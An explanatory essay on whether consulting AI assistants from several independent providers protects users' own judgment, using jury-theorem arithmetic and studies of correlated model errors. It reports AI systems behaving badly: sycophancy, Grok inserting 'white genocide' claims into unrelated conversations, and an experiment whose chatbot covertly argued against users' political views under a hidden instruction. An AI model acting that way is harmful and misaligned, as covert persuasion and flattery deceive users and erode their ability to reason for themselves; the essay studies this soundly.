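# Independent AI Providers as a Safeguard for Users' Own Judgment

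## What is being proposed, and what would it protect?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language, and a growing number of people use one as an adviser. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults said they use chatbots, up from a third two years earlier. About one adult in four uses them every day. Each assistant has a developer, the company or body that trains the underlying model, and a provider, the company that offers the assistant to the public. Often one firm is both, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT, Google for Gemini and Anthropic for Claude.

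A search engine returns a page of competing sources for the reader to compare, while an assistant searches, filters and summarises the sources itself and returns one answer. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) describes this pattern as an emerging "AI oracle". Whoever controls the oracle could steer users, which means shaping their conclusions toward what the provider or the model favours rather than what the users' own reasons support. The proposal to guard against this with several independent advisers comes in two forms, advice to individuals and public policy.

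### A habit and a policy

The proposed habit is to put important questions to assistants from two or three developers and compare the answers. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of how people use advice from several AIs, likens this to seeking a second opinion in medicine. In late 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, wrote a small program for this purpose called LLM Council (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model that runs today's assistants). According to his description, reproduced in Language Log's *LLM Council*, the program queries several companies' models "instead of asking a question to your favorite LLM provider". The models then review and rank one another's work, and a "Chairman" model writes the final response. Karpathy's description concerns the quality of the answer and does not address the user's independence of mind. A user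 who reads only the chairman's response is still relying on a single adviser.

Philosophers have come closer to the argument from independence. *AI Moral Enhancement* (Volkman and Gabriels, 2023) rejects the idea of an AI that hands down correct moral answers. It proposes instead a virtual Socrates, Epictetus and Confucius as "AI mentors", each with its own point of view, that debate with the user and one another. The paper compares this to a library, remarking that no competent philosopher would tell a student that one book contains all of morality. The user stays in charge as editor and publisher of the conversation. But the mentors are modules within one system, and nothing in the argument requires rival companies to build them. To support a variety of providers as well as viewpoints, the argument needs a further premise about who controls the system.

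A post on the forum LessWrong, *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, supplies part of that premise. It argues that when millions of people consult the same model, they adopt whatever moral commitment its makers optimised for without having chosen it, and lose any outside source to check it against. The post recommends better habits and better design in general terms, but does not recommend using models from several companies.

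The best-known advocate on the policy side is probably Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. In a keynote at UN Open Source Week 2026, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he argued that AI systems will soon mediate nearly all the information people receive and that no such system is free of bias. He said culture and democracy are in danger if a handful of American and Chinese companies own all of these systems, and that people need a wide diversity of assistants "for the same reason we need a high diversity of the press". *Epistemic Subordination* (2026) doubts that the legal tools for press pluralism carry over to a technology with no editorial gate to regulate. LeCun proposes an open model that many countries and institutions would train together and anyone could adapt. He helped start such an effort, Project Tapestry, so he has a stake in the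 conclusion. His proposal is also slightly at odds with his call for diversity, because assistants built on the same model may share its mistakes.

Other papers support a similar policy for different reasons. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, calls, among many other proposals, for AI knowledge systems that are decentralised "rather than owned by a single entity". *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) recommends more openness about training, monitoring of how similar models are, subsidies for unusual systems and limits on concentration. Its main aim is to keep the training data of future models varied, and any protection of users' freedom of judgment is a side benefit. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that a civilisation with many institutions survives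 shocks because those institutions fail for unrelated reasons. It contrasts this with the market for business access to language models, where three companies held an estimated 88% share by late 2025. That figure covers what firms buy for their own software, so it is weak evidence about which assistants people use at home.

The policy also has opponents. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical defence of using one algorithm for many decisions, finds that the common objections to monoculture mostly fail. It grants that several algorithms carry more information than one, provided each is at least as good as the single one.

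### What one adviser can do to a judgment

A surgeon has offered to operate on a woman's worn, painful knee. She knows she wants less pain and better movement two years from now, and her question is whether the operation or a course of exercise would do more to achieve that. This question has a right answer, even if nobody can be certain of it today. Her neighbour has to vote on a half-percent sales tax that would pay for more buses. How much the tax would raise, who would pay it and how many people would ride are also factual questions. But two voters who agree on every figure can still vote differently, because one gives more weight to people without cars and the other to shoppers on low incomes, who would feel the tax most. No expert can settle for him how much each group should count.

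Suppose each of them asks one assistant. No answer can contain everything, so the assistant has to choose what to include. It may tell the patient what share of people were satisfied after surgery and leave out how people fared with exercise alone. Even if every sentence she reads is true, she has no way to notice what is missing. The assistant also chooses the wording. "Nine in ten patients have no serious complication" and "one in ten has a serious complication" report the same fact but leave different impressions, and the voter will hear "half a cent on the dollar" differently from "two million dollars a year out of local tills".

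Marchal and colleagues expect personalisation to make omission worse. An assistant built for ease may offer only the most efficient path to an answer and cut the detours where people find things they were not looking for. It may also withhold material that it classes as too complex or too distressing for the user. They also include sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. An assistant that has registered the patient's fear of surgery can simply confirm it. Marchal and colleagues give no measurements to support these forecasts, which concern systems more autonomous than those most people used at the time.

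A tired or uncertain user may also accept an assistant's recommendation as the default. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal voter who wanted help with the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude is trained to steer away from political questions that could expose a bias, so she asked more specifically for strategic options that might stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude then advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, and both Bass and Raman advanced. The voter set the goal herself, but Claude picked the candidate to serve it. Whether that counts as help or steering depends on whether her reasons supported that choice, which she could hardly judge from a single answer.

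People tend to go along with AI advice. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reviews earlier work on this, including an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found the effect its title describes even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate.

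There is reason to worry that a provider could deliberately change its users' views. In May 2025 Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) opens with that episode and provides the best measurement so far of how much a provider could shift people's views. The researchers built a chatbot, recruited registered voters in three US states, and let them use it for four weeks so that they would come to trust it. They then randomly split 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could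 come up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against the user's view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which measure change relative to how widely people's views differ. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In terms of support for a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The uncertainty range for the 1-point estimate is −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert effect on that measure could be zero. On the finer three-question scale, the covert effect was small but statistically significant.

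Much of the gap between the covert and open effects arose because the covert chatbot had few chances to make its argument. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never received the message, even though the researchers had added features to the platform to encourage economic topics. The message was also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open debate. Among people who did receive the covert argument, Velez and colleagues estimate a shift of 0.068 standard deviations, still a fraction of the open effect. People who had more of these conversations did not shift more than people who had few.

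This is reassuring about the danger of a company slipping its politics into chats about holidays and spreadsheets, but less so about the patient and the voter, who raise the subject themselves and want a full answer. A side experiment on the same platform is closer to their situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present either a favourable view of social media or a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The 21-point figure was measured immediately after the conversation, and some of that effect would presumably have faded.

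Such requests are rare in politics. In one week of September 2026, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. Even so, one conversation in ten thousand involves a fair number of voters when an assistant has many millions of users. The experiment tested an instruction on one topic, and participants could compare the instructed chatbot with the one they had used for a month. It did not measure unintended bias. If a bias were present across every topic from the first day, users would have no earlier version to compare it with.

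### Three accounts of autonomy

If the advice is good and the patient gets the right treatment, she may not have lost anything. That depends on what makes a judgment her own, and philosophers have answered that question differently.

Some hold that a person judges for herself when she weighs the reasons and could explain her conclusion. Marchal and colleagues borrow the notion of epistemic agency from the philosophers Gunn and Lynch, which in its narrow sense means reflecting on and questioning one's own beliefs. Volkman and Gabriels add that moral judgment is a skill that weakens without exercise, so an adviser that makes the judgment for its user leaves her less able to check its advice next time. On this account, a second assistant helps only if it gives the user more to weigh. If she asks three assistants and adopts the majority view without considering their reasons, she has delegated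 the decision as completely as if she had asked one. A single assistant might even do better by declining to decide for her. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with AI models, catalogues replies in which the assistant asks what matters most to the user, admits that experts disagree, or tells her that the decision is hers.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz held that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options and independence from coercion and manipulation, as well as the ability to think for themselves. He imagined a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to survive. The man has a sound mind, but he can choose only such things as when to eat and whether to scratch his left ear, so he does not lead an autonomous life. Raz was writing about careers, relationships and the other choices that make up a life, so applying his requirement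 for adequate options to advisers extends his argument. The extension seems natural, though, and Raz's demand for quality would apply to advisers too. If ten assistants all omit exercise when a patient asks about knees, having ten of them adds nothing that matters to the patient's options.

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) argues that a person is unfree when someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if that power goes unused. The slave of a kindly master is still a slave, because the kindness could end tomorrow and the slave could do nothing to prevent it. By that standard, a voter who depends on one assistant has a complaint even while it treats him fairly, since the provider could change its hidden instructions overnight. The findings of Velez and colleagues bear on this argument but don't settle it. If covert instructions can move opinion only slightly, the power to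 issue them is smaller than people feared, but the provider still has a larger power over the answers to questions that users themselves bring. Adding providers is one remedy for Pettit's concern, but outside audits of what an assistant tells people would also check its provider's power.

A workable definition of autonomy of judgment, drawing on all these accounts, is a person's capacity to reach conclusions by weighing reasons herself, free of hidden or inescapable influence by an adviser. The word "hidden" addresses the concern about manipulation, and "inescapable" addresses the concern about missing alternatives and unchecked power.

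### The case for simply deferring

The main challenge is that weighing reasons oneself may be a mistake. Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), argued that when someone is recognisably more reliable than I am on some subject, her verdict should pre-empt my own reasons, replacing them rather than being weighed alongside them. The idea comes from Raz, who made a similar claim about the commands of legitimate authorities. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out a version for AI, called AI Preemptionism, and argues against it.

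The supporting argument appeals to track records. For example, an assistant might answer 90 out of 100 yes-or-no medical questions correctly, while a patient on her own answers 70 correctly, with unrelated mistakes. They will both be right on 63 questions and both wrong on 3. On the remaining 34 they disagree, and there the assistant is right 27 times and the patient 7. If she always follows the assistant, she scores 90. If she backs her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she scores 80 on average, so relying on her own judgment loses her ten correct answers.

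Lange replies that the familiar objections to pre-emption become stronger with AI. A human expert who is out of her depth may show it to a layperson by hesitating, contradicting herself or visibly straying from the methods of her field. An AI system gives fewer such signs, and its good record makes it easy for people to assume that it has already considered everything they know. If it gives a verdict without intelligible reasons, a user who has discarded her own reasons has none left. Lange therefore defends a total evidence view, on which a person should treat a reliable system's output as a strong reason and weigh it together with her other reasons. She should defer to the system unless the question lies outside the area in which it has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or repeated error, she knows something it probably did not consider, or a comparably reliable human or AI authority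 disagrees. In those cases, she should hold back or reconsider.

The two positions are therefore closer than they first sound. In the example, the patient gains by overruling the assistant only if she is right in more than half of the cases she picks, and Lange's conditions can be read as a guide to finding such cases. For example, she may have had a blood clot after an earlier operation and never mentioned it. The condition about disagreement matters most for this proposal, because a person with one assistant will rarely find out that it applies. A second assistant of similar quality can reveal the disagreement. A defender of pre-emption might answer that the patient should then find out which assistant is more reliable and follow that one. This is hard to fault when their records clearly differ.

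The argument from track records has a different problem in the voter's case, because there is no record of which votes on past local taxes were correct. As Volkman and Gabriels point out about moral questions generally, we could check a machine's answers only if we already knew the right ones. The assistant may well deserve deference on how much the tax will raise, but it has no comparable record on how to weigh a bus route against higher prices in the shops, and that question may decide the vote.

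### Comparison, exit and rivalry

If autonomy of judgment is worth protecting, several providers might protect it in three ways, which make quite different demands on the user.

Comparing answers is the most direct safeguard. If the patient reads one answer that dwells on surgery and another that opens with exercise, she can see that somebody chose what to put first. She can then ask each assistant about what the other reported. The voter may see from the disagreement which parts of his question are factual and which depend on weighing interests. Comparison helps only when the answers differ on points that matter, because it can't reveal an error or omission that both assistants share. It also takes time and attention, and the patient still has to work out which answer is better.

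Being able to leave requires less of a user than comparing assistants does. She may use one assistant for years without comparing it with others, as long as she could switch if she came to distrust it. The alternatives protect her by being available, as Raz's condition would lead one to expect. They protect against loss of access as well as bias. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models, as the technology news site Maddyness reported. People abroad who relied on one of those models needed another provider.

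Competition between providers could protect even a user who never notices slanted answers, if enough other users do. A provider that expects to lose customers when it slants its answers has a reason not to, and this is the sort of check on power that Pettit calls for. Velez and colleagues found some evidence that users respond this way. People in the covert group rated the chatbot as somewhat more biased than people with the unmodified version did, and were 0.113 standard deviations less inclined to keep using it. The two groups sent about the same number of messages, but the researchers were paying everyone to keep chatting, so the experiment cannot show whether the covert group would have left. It is also unclear what kind of answers competition rewards. A voter who enjoys hearing that his first instinct was right has no complaint that would make him switch providers, and a provider that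 wants to keep him has little reason to correct him.

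## When do several assistants serve better than the best single one?

Comparing assistants is worth the trouble for the patient with the worn knee only if it makes her more likely to choose the better treatment. We can partly calculate how much more likely, and the calculation suits her question well because the question has two possible answers, surgery or exercise, one of which is right.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

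In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how reliable a majority vote is when every voter can be wrong. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) sets out his theorem and its conditions. The voters choose by simple majority between two options, one of which is correct, and each option is equally likely beforehand to be the correct one. The voters' answers are independent, and all voters are equally likely to be right. If each voter is right more than half of the time, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its reliability approaches 100%. If each voter is right less than half of the time, the majority's reliability falls toward zero as the group grows.

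Suppose the patient asks three assistants that each answer 70% of questions like hers correctly. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 44.1%, because any of the three may be the one in error. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. For an odd number n of advisers, each right with probability p, the general formula adds up such terms for every possible size of a correct majority:

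P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k assistants out of n. Five assistants give 83.7%, so the second extra pair adds less than the first.

A person who consults only two assistants gains nothing from voting, since a disagreement leaves her with a tie, but she does learn how far to trust the answer. Two independent assistants that are each 70% accurate agree 58% of the time, and when they agree they are right 84.5% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, she knows that one of them is wrong, which she could not have learned from a single answer.

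### What shared mistakes cost

Two competent assistants will often give the same answer simply because it is true, and the theorem is compatible with that kind of agreement. It assumes conditional independence, which means that once the right answer is fixed, one assistant's answer gives no further information about what another will say. Suppose exercise is in fact better for this patient, and two assistants are each right 80% of the time. If one of them has wrongly recommended surgery, the other should still have only its usual 20% chance of making the same mistake.

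When that holds, both assistants are right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%. They agree in 68% of cases, and their shared answer is right in 94% of those (64 out of 68), so the patient can put a lot of trust in it. Now suppose the second assistant copies the first in 60% of cases and works out its own answer in the rest. It is still right 80% of the time, so the patient can't detect the copying from its accuracy. But both assistants are now right in 73.6% of cases and both wrong in 13.6%. They agree more often, in 87% of cases, but their shared answer is right only 84% of the time, so the patient has less reason to trust it.

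Copying can do even more damage in a large group. Grofman and colleagues report a theorem by Owen about voters who sometimes follow an opinion leader. If everyone is right 60% of the time when thinking alone, and each voter has just a 20% chance of copying the leader, a thousand voters do no better than one. When the leader is wrong, only the 80% who think for themselves can be right, and 60% of them are, which makes 48% of the whole group, so the majority is wrong whenever the leader is.

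Assistants can make the same mistakes without copying each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to assume that votes are independent as long as no voter influences another. Shared evidence and ways of thinking also make people right or wrong together. If the best-known trials of knee surgery were flawed, assistants that relied on them would tend to make the same error.

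The entry also explains why it is hard to remove this problem by treating the state of the evidence as given. The advisers' remaining errors may well be independent, but where the evidence is misleading, each adviser is probably right less than half of the time, and adding advisers makes the majority more likely to be wrong. In a later version of the theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann, which allows for misleading evidence, larger groups still do better overall, but their reliability levels off at roughly the share of questions on which the evidence supports the right answer.

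An example with invented numbers shows how quickly that limit takes effect. Suppose the medical literature is sound on five-sixths of questions like the patient's and misleading on the rest. Each assistant is right 80% of the time where the literature is sound and 20% of the time where it is misleading, so each assistant's overall accuracy is again 70%.

| Assistants asked | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if all rely on the same literature |
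|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| Very many | approaches 100% | approaches 83.3% |

The patient would barely notice the difference with three assistants. With a very large number, she would still be wrong on one question in six, and about four out of five assistants would give her the same wrong answer on those questions.

### How many advisers is that really?

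Sometimes the patient wants a number instead of a verdict, such as how many points the operation would take off her pain on a 100-point scale. She can then average the estimates. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two assistants, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If all the estimates are equally precise, averaging n of them multiplies the variance of the error by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Averaging m fully independent estimates would multiply it by 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of advisers:

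m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With five assistants and a correlation r of 0.5, the equivalent number of independent assistants, m, is 5/3, or about 1.7. If a single estimate is typically off by 10 points, the average of the five is off by 7.7, compared with 4.5 for five independent estimates. Adding more assistants soon helps little, because m cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived the general result that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

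Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models from seven families and found an average error correlation of 0.391. At that correlation, the nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent advisers, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6.

The formula is exact for averages of this kind but only a rule of thumb for votes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) constructs a case where it misleads. All three advisers are correct together 50% of the time, exactly two are correct 30% of the time, and none is correct the remaining 20%. Each is correct 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of about 0.52, so the effective number of advisers is about 1.5. Yet their majority is correct 80% of the time, slightly more than the 78.4% that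 independent advisers would reach, because two mistaken advisers never outvote a correct one. A measured correlation is good evidence that a group holds less information than its size suggests, but the accuracy of a vote also depends on which errors occur together.

### When the best adviser should not be outvoted

Suppose now that the assistants are not equally good. One is right 95% of the time and the other two 80%, with independent errors. The majority is then right 94.4% of the time, so the patient would do slightly better by listening to the best assistant alone. The 94.4% is the sum of the chances that all three are right (60.8%), that the best and exactly one of the others are right (30.4%), and that the best is wrong but both others are right (3.2%).

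Grofman and colleagues give the rule for combining unequal advisers, which several researchers derived separately. Each adviser's vote should be weighted in proportion to the logarithm of its odds of being right, log(p/(1 − p)). Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the odds. The best assistant's odds are 19 to 1. The other two each have odds of 4 to 1, which multiply to 16 to 1. That is less than 19 to 1, so the patient should follow the best assistant even when both of the others disagree with it. If three assistants with 80% accuracy all disagreed with it, their combined odds would be 64 to 1, and the patient should go with them.

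Small changes in accuracy can change who should decide. In one example from Grofman and colleagues, three advisers have accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, and the best of them should decide alone. If the weakest improves to 65%, a simple majority becomes the best rule. Their other example has two advisers at 90% and three at 60%. A simple majority is slightly less accurate than one 90% adviser alone, but a weighted vote reaches 93%. The weaker advisers help because they can break a tie between the two strong ones.

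Even when the two weaker assistants should never outvote the best one, their answers are still useful to the patient. With accuracies of 95%, 80% and 80%, all three agree 61% of the time, and the shared answer is then almost certainly right (99.7%). In another 32% of cases, one weaker assistant disagrees with the best and the other agrees, and the best assistant's chance of being right stays at 95%. In the remaining 7%, both disagree with the best. This 7% consists of 3.8% where the best assistant is right and 3.2% where it is wrong, so its chance of being right falls to 54%. The patient would still do slightly better to follow it than to go against it, but she would be foolish to schedule an operation on a 54% chance without asking anyone else. If she took those cases to her doctor and settled four out of five of them correctly, her overall accuracy would rise from 95% to 96.8%.

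This warning is much less useful if the two weaker assistants share their mistakes. If one copies the other in 60% of cases, as in the earlier example, they jointly disagree with the best assistant more often, and the best assistant has a 78% chance of being right when they do. The majority vote also becomes much less accurate, at 86%, because the weaker pair outvotes the best assistant with a shared error far more often.

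All of this assumes that the patient knows which assistant is best. She might try to work it out using a theorem by Feld that Grofman and colleagues call "Correcting a True-False Exam Without an Answer Key". If errors are independent, an assistant that often sides with the majority is probably accurate. This works in the example, where the best assistant sides with the majority 93% of the time and each of the others 84%. But with the same copying between the weaker two, the best assistant sides with the majority 83% of the time and each of the others 94%, so the patient would conclude that the best assistant was the worst. She needs to check the assistants against the truth, such as with questions whose answers she already knows or later learns.

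### Why competent advisers split

A patient who consults many assistants will see them disagree, and she may take that as a sign that the whole exercise has failed. Sasahara and colleagues examine how often this happens when nothing has gone wrong. They keep Condorcet's assumptions, with n independent advisers who are each right with probability p, and define visible dissent as a split with at least two advisers on each side. A lone dissenter does not count, partly because one adviser's slip is enough to produce one. Writing q for 1 − p, the chance of visible dissent is:

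P(split) = 1 − q^(n − 1) × (np + q) − p^(n − 1) × (nq + p)

The last term is the chance that at most one adviser is wrong, and the term before it is the chance that at most one is right. The remaining probability is the chance of a visible split, with at least two advisers on each side, so the formula needs at least four advisers.

Five advisers with 70% accuracy split three to two in 44% of cases. How much the patient should trust the majority then depends on the size of its lead:

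| Vote among five advisers | How often it happens | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 98.6% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 92.7% |
| 3–2 | 44% | 70% |

A three-to-two vote gives her no more information than a single adviser would have. The majority's overall accuracy of 83.7% is an average over these three situations, so once she has seen the votes, she should use the figure in the relevant row instead.

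As more advisers join, a correct majority and a visible split both become more likely. Sasahara and colleagues compare how quickly each approaches certainty. If each adviser is right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, then in a large group each additional adviser multiplies the chance of near-unanimity by roughly p and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(pq). At an accuracy of 0.7 these factors are 0.70 and 0.92, so the chance of near-unanimity falls faster. At 0.9 they are 0.90 and 0.60, so the chance of a wrong majority falls faster. The factors are equal when p = 4q, which is an accuracy of 0.8. At or above that accuracy, a correct majority is always more likely than a visible split. Below it, the split eventually becomes more likely, first with 6 advisers at an accuracy of 0.6 and with 14 at 0.7.

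This crossing is easy to overinterpret, because a panel can split and still have a correct majority. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the panel splits in 95% of cases, the majority is right in 94%, and both happen in 89%. About four of the fourteen will be wrong on a typical question, so competent and independent advisers should produce a divided panel. Even when the vote is as close as eight to six, the majority is right 84.5% of the time. The majority also keeps improving as more advisers are added beyond the crossing, so reaching it is not a reason to stop asking. Sasahara and colleagues offer the crossing as a guide for designers who have to test how best to present disagreement to users.

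The model also depends on accuracy on the particular question, which an assistant's average score doesn't show. Sasahara and colleagues compare 14 advisers with 70% accuracy on every question to 14 with 89% accuracy on half of the questions and 51% on the other half. Both groups have the same average, but in the second the majority is right only 76% of the time, and a split is less likely than a correct majority, whereas in the first it is more likely. For somebody who uses two or three assistants, the chance of any disagreement is more relevant than the formula for visible dissent. At 70% accuracy, that chance is 42% with two assistants and 63% with three.

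Rare disagreement among assistants can be a sign that they share errors. Sasahara and colleagues simulated groups of 14 advisers, each 70% accurate. The advisers split on 95% of questions when their errors were independent, 82.5% when the errors were mildly correlated, and 63% when the correlation was stronger. All 14 would be wrong together about once in twenty million questions with independent errors, but this happened about once in 2,000 questions with mild correlation and once in 66 with stronger correlation. The user would see the same complete agreement as when all 14 were right. A group may also rarely split because the questions are easy, so she would need to know how hard they were before suspecting shared errors.

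### Counting one source twice

Suppose the patient has read three independent reports on knee surgery, each with a 70% chance of pointing to the right treatment. If she follows the majority, she will be right 78.4% of the time. She then asks an assistant, whose answer rests entirely on one of the three reports. If she counts it as a fourth opinion, that report has two votes, and her accuracy falls to 74.2% (she tosses a coin when the votes tie). If she also counts a second assistant that relies on the same report, that report has three of the five votes and always determines the majority, so her accuracy falls to 70%, the same as if she had read only that report.

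Economists call this habit correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as mistaking agreement between sources for independent corroboration. In the best-known experiment on it, reported in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked people, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to guess how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw the first computer's estimate and three messages, each of which averaged that estimate with one from another computer. Participants had a diagram of the arrangement and had to pass a quiz on it before starting. The second group could undo the averaging with simple arithmetic, so both groups had the same information.

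In one task the true number was 10,000 and the four estimates were 2,543, 10,780, 6,898 and 8,708, which average 7,232. The first estimate was far too low, and it lowered every message the second group saw. The median guess was 7,232 among people who saw the separate estimates and 6,200 among those who saw the mixed messages. Averaging the mixed messages would have given 4,888. The two groups' guesses differed significantly in the expected direction in nine of the ten tasks. Participants who saw the mixed messages earned about €2.70 less, almost half of what people typically earned for accuracy.

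Enke and Zimmermann also estimated how far each person ignored the overlap, on a scale from 0 (fully correcting for it) to 1 (ignoring it). The median was 0.68 with mixed messages and 0.05 with separate estimates. Most people were close to one end or the other. Tripling the payment made participants spend more time on the tasks but hardly changed the median, which was 0.65. With only two computers and one mixed message, the median fell to zero. In another version, each participant worked with both the separate and the mixed information, which drew their attention to the difference, and the great majority gave sensible answers.

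People therefore seem to have more trouble noticing the overlap than doing the sums. That is mildly encouraging, because a warning could help them notice it. But the participants in Bonn knew exactly which computer had contributed to which message. Users of AI assistants don't have that information, so even those alert to shared sources would have to guess how much two assistants have in common.

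People can also err the other way. *Belief formation under signal correlation* (Hossain and Okui, 2024) again found that participants neglected correlation, but also that they misjudged how much individual signals vary. In the paper's models, people with both biases give too much weight to strongly correlated signals and too little to weakly correlated ones. Someone who chose advisers this way would undervalue the sources that have the most to add. Discussion may not correct the neglect of correlation. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas in which both individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent.

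The patient's own opinion can also rest on some of the same evidence as the assistant's. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who combines her own evidence with an AI's without allowing for the overlap. If the overlap is large enough, a more capable AI can make her less accurate, because it gives her more evidence to count twice. Distrusting the AI can partly protect her, since she then gives less weight to everything it says.

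Data from Kong and colleagues suggest that double-counting is not always the main problem. They analysed answers from 643 people who worked on multiple-choice questions with one of two 2024 models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and GPT-4o alone would have beaten the people it was helping. The overlap in these data was too small to measure well how much people neglected it, so the experiment doesn't show that correlation neglect is harmless. People who compare several assistants with similar training could face much more overlap.

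One precaution is to form an opinion before asking. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure based on this with ten existing datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. A person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. Judging separately did not make the errors fully independent. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided with the AI slightly more often than not, presumably because the cases that mislead machines often mislead people too. The procedure also needs a second competent person in a fifth to a half of cases, which a hospital can arrange more easily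 than a patient at home.

### Why the tax vote is different

The patient's neighbour, who has to vote on a sales tax for buses, can use this arithmetic for only part of his question. Averaging several estimates of how much money the tax will raise, or of how many new riders the buses will gain, should help. But if every assistant starts from the transit agency's own projections, he has little more than one estimate of each.

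Whether the voter should vote for the tax also depends on how much weight he gives to people without cars and to shoppers on low incomes. The jury theorem applies only if some fact makes one answer correct, whatever the advisers say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether moral and political questions have such facts, and notes that a standard a society has already agreed on might be enough. Even if there is a right answer about the tax, the voter has no track record to tell him whether p, each assistant's chance of being right, is above one half. If it were below, consulting more assistants would make the majority less likely to be right.

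If four out of five assistants favour the tax, he should not treat that as strong evidence that the tax is right, because the developers may have trained their models toward similar values. If the assistants split, perhaps none has made a mistake, since they may agree on all the figures but weigh the two groups differently. Sasahara and colleagues exclude questions of policy fairness from their model for this reason. They warn that a system which handles millions of queries can hide legitimate disagreement if it treats a contested issue as settled, and they argue that an AI system should not decide alone which questions count as settled.

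The voter could also describe his priorities and ask each assistant which vote fits them best. That narrower question is more likely to have a right answer. But all the assistants would be working from the same description, so if he forgot to mention that his mother takes the bus to her dialysis appointments, asking five of them instead of one would not correct the omission.

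## How alike are the answers of assistants from different developers?

A second assistant helps the patient with the worn knee only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Researchers have mostly used exam questions to measure whether assistants make the same mistakes, because an answer key shows which answers are wrong.

### Sharing a wrong answer

The largest measurement comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project. For every pair of models, they picked out the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. The average was 42% on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM.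 Models that chose at random among the wrong options would have coincided 13% and 33% of the time. (Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, and the HELM questions have four.)

Two models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies, but only by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM, after adjusting for accuracy and some other features. Accuracy mattered more than company on HELM, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with a typical other model about 5.5 points more often, whether or not the same company made both. One pair, from Google and the business software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

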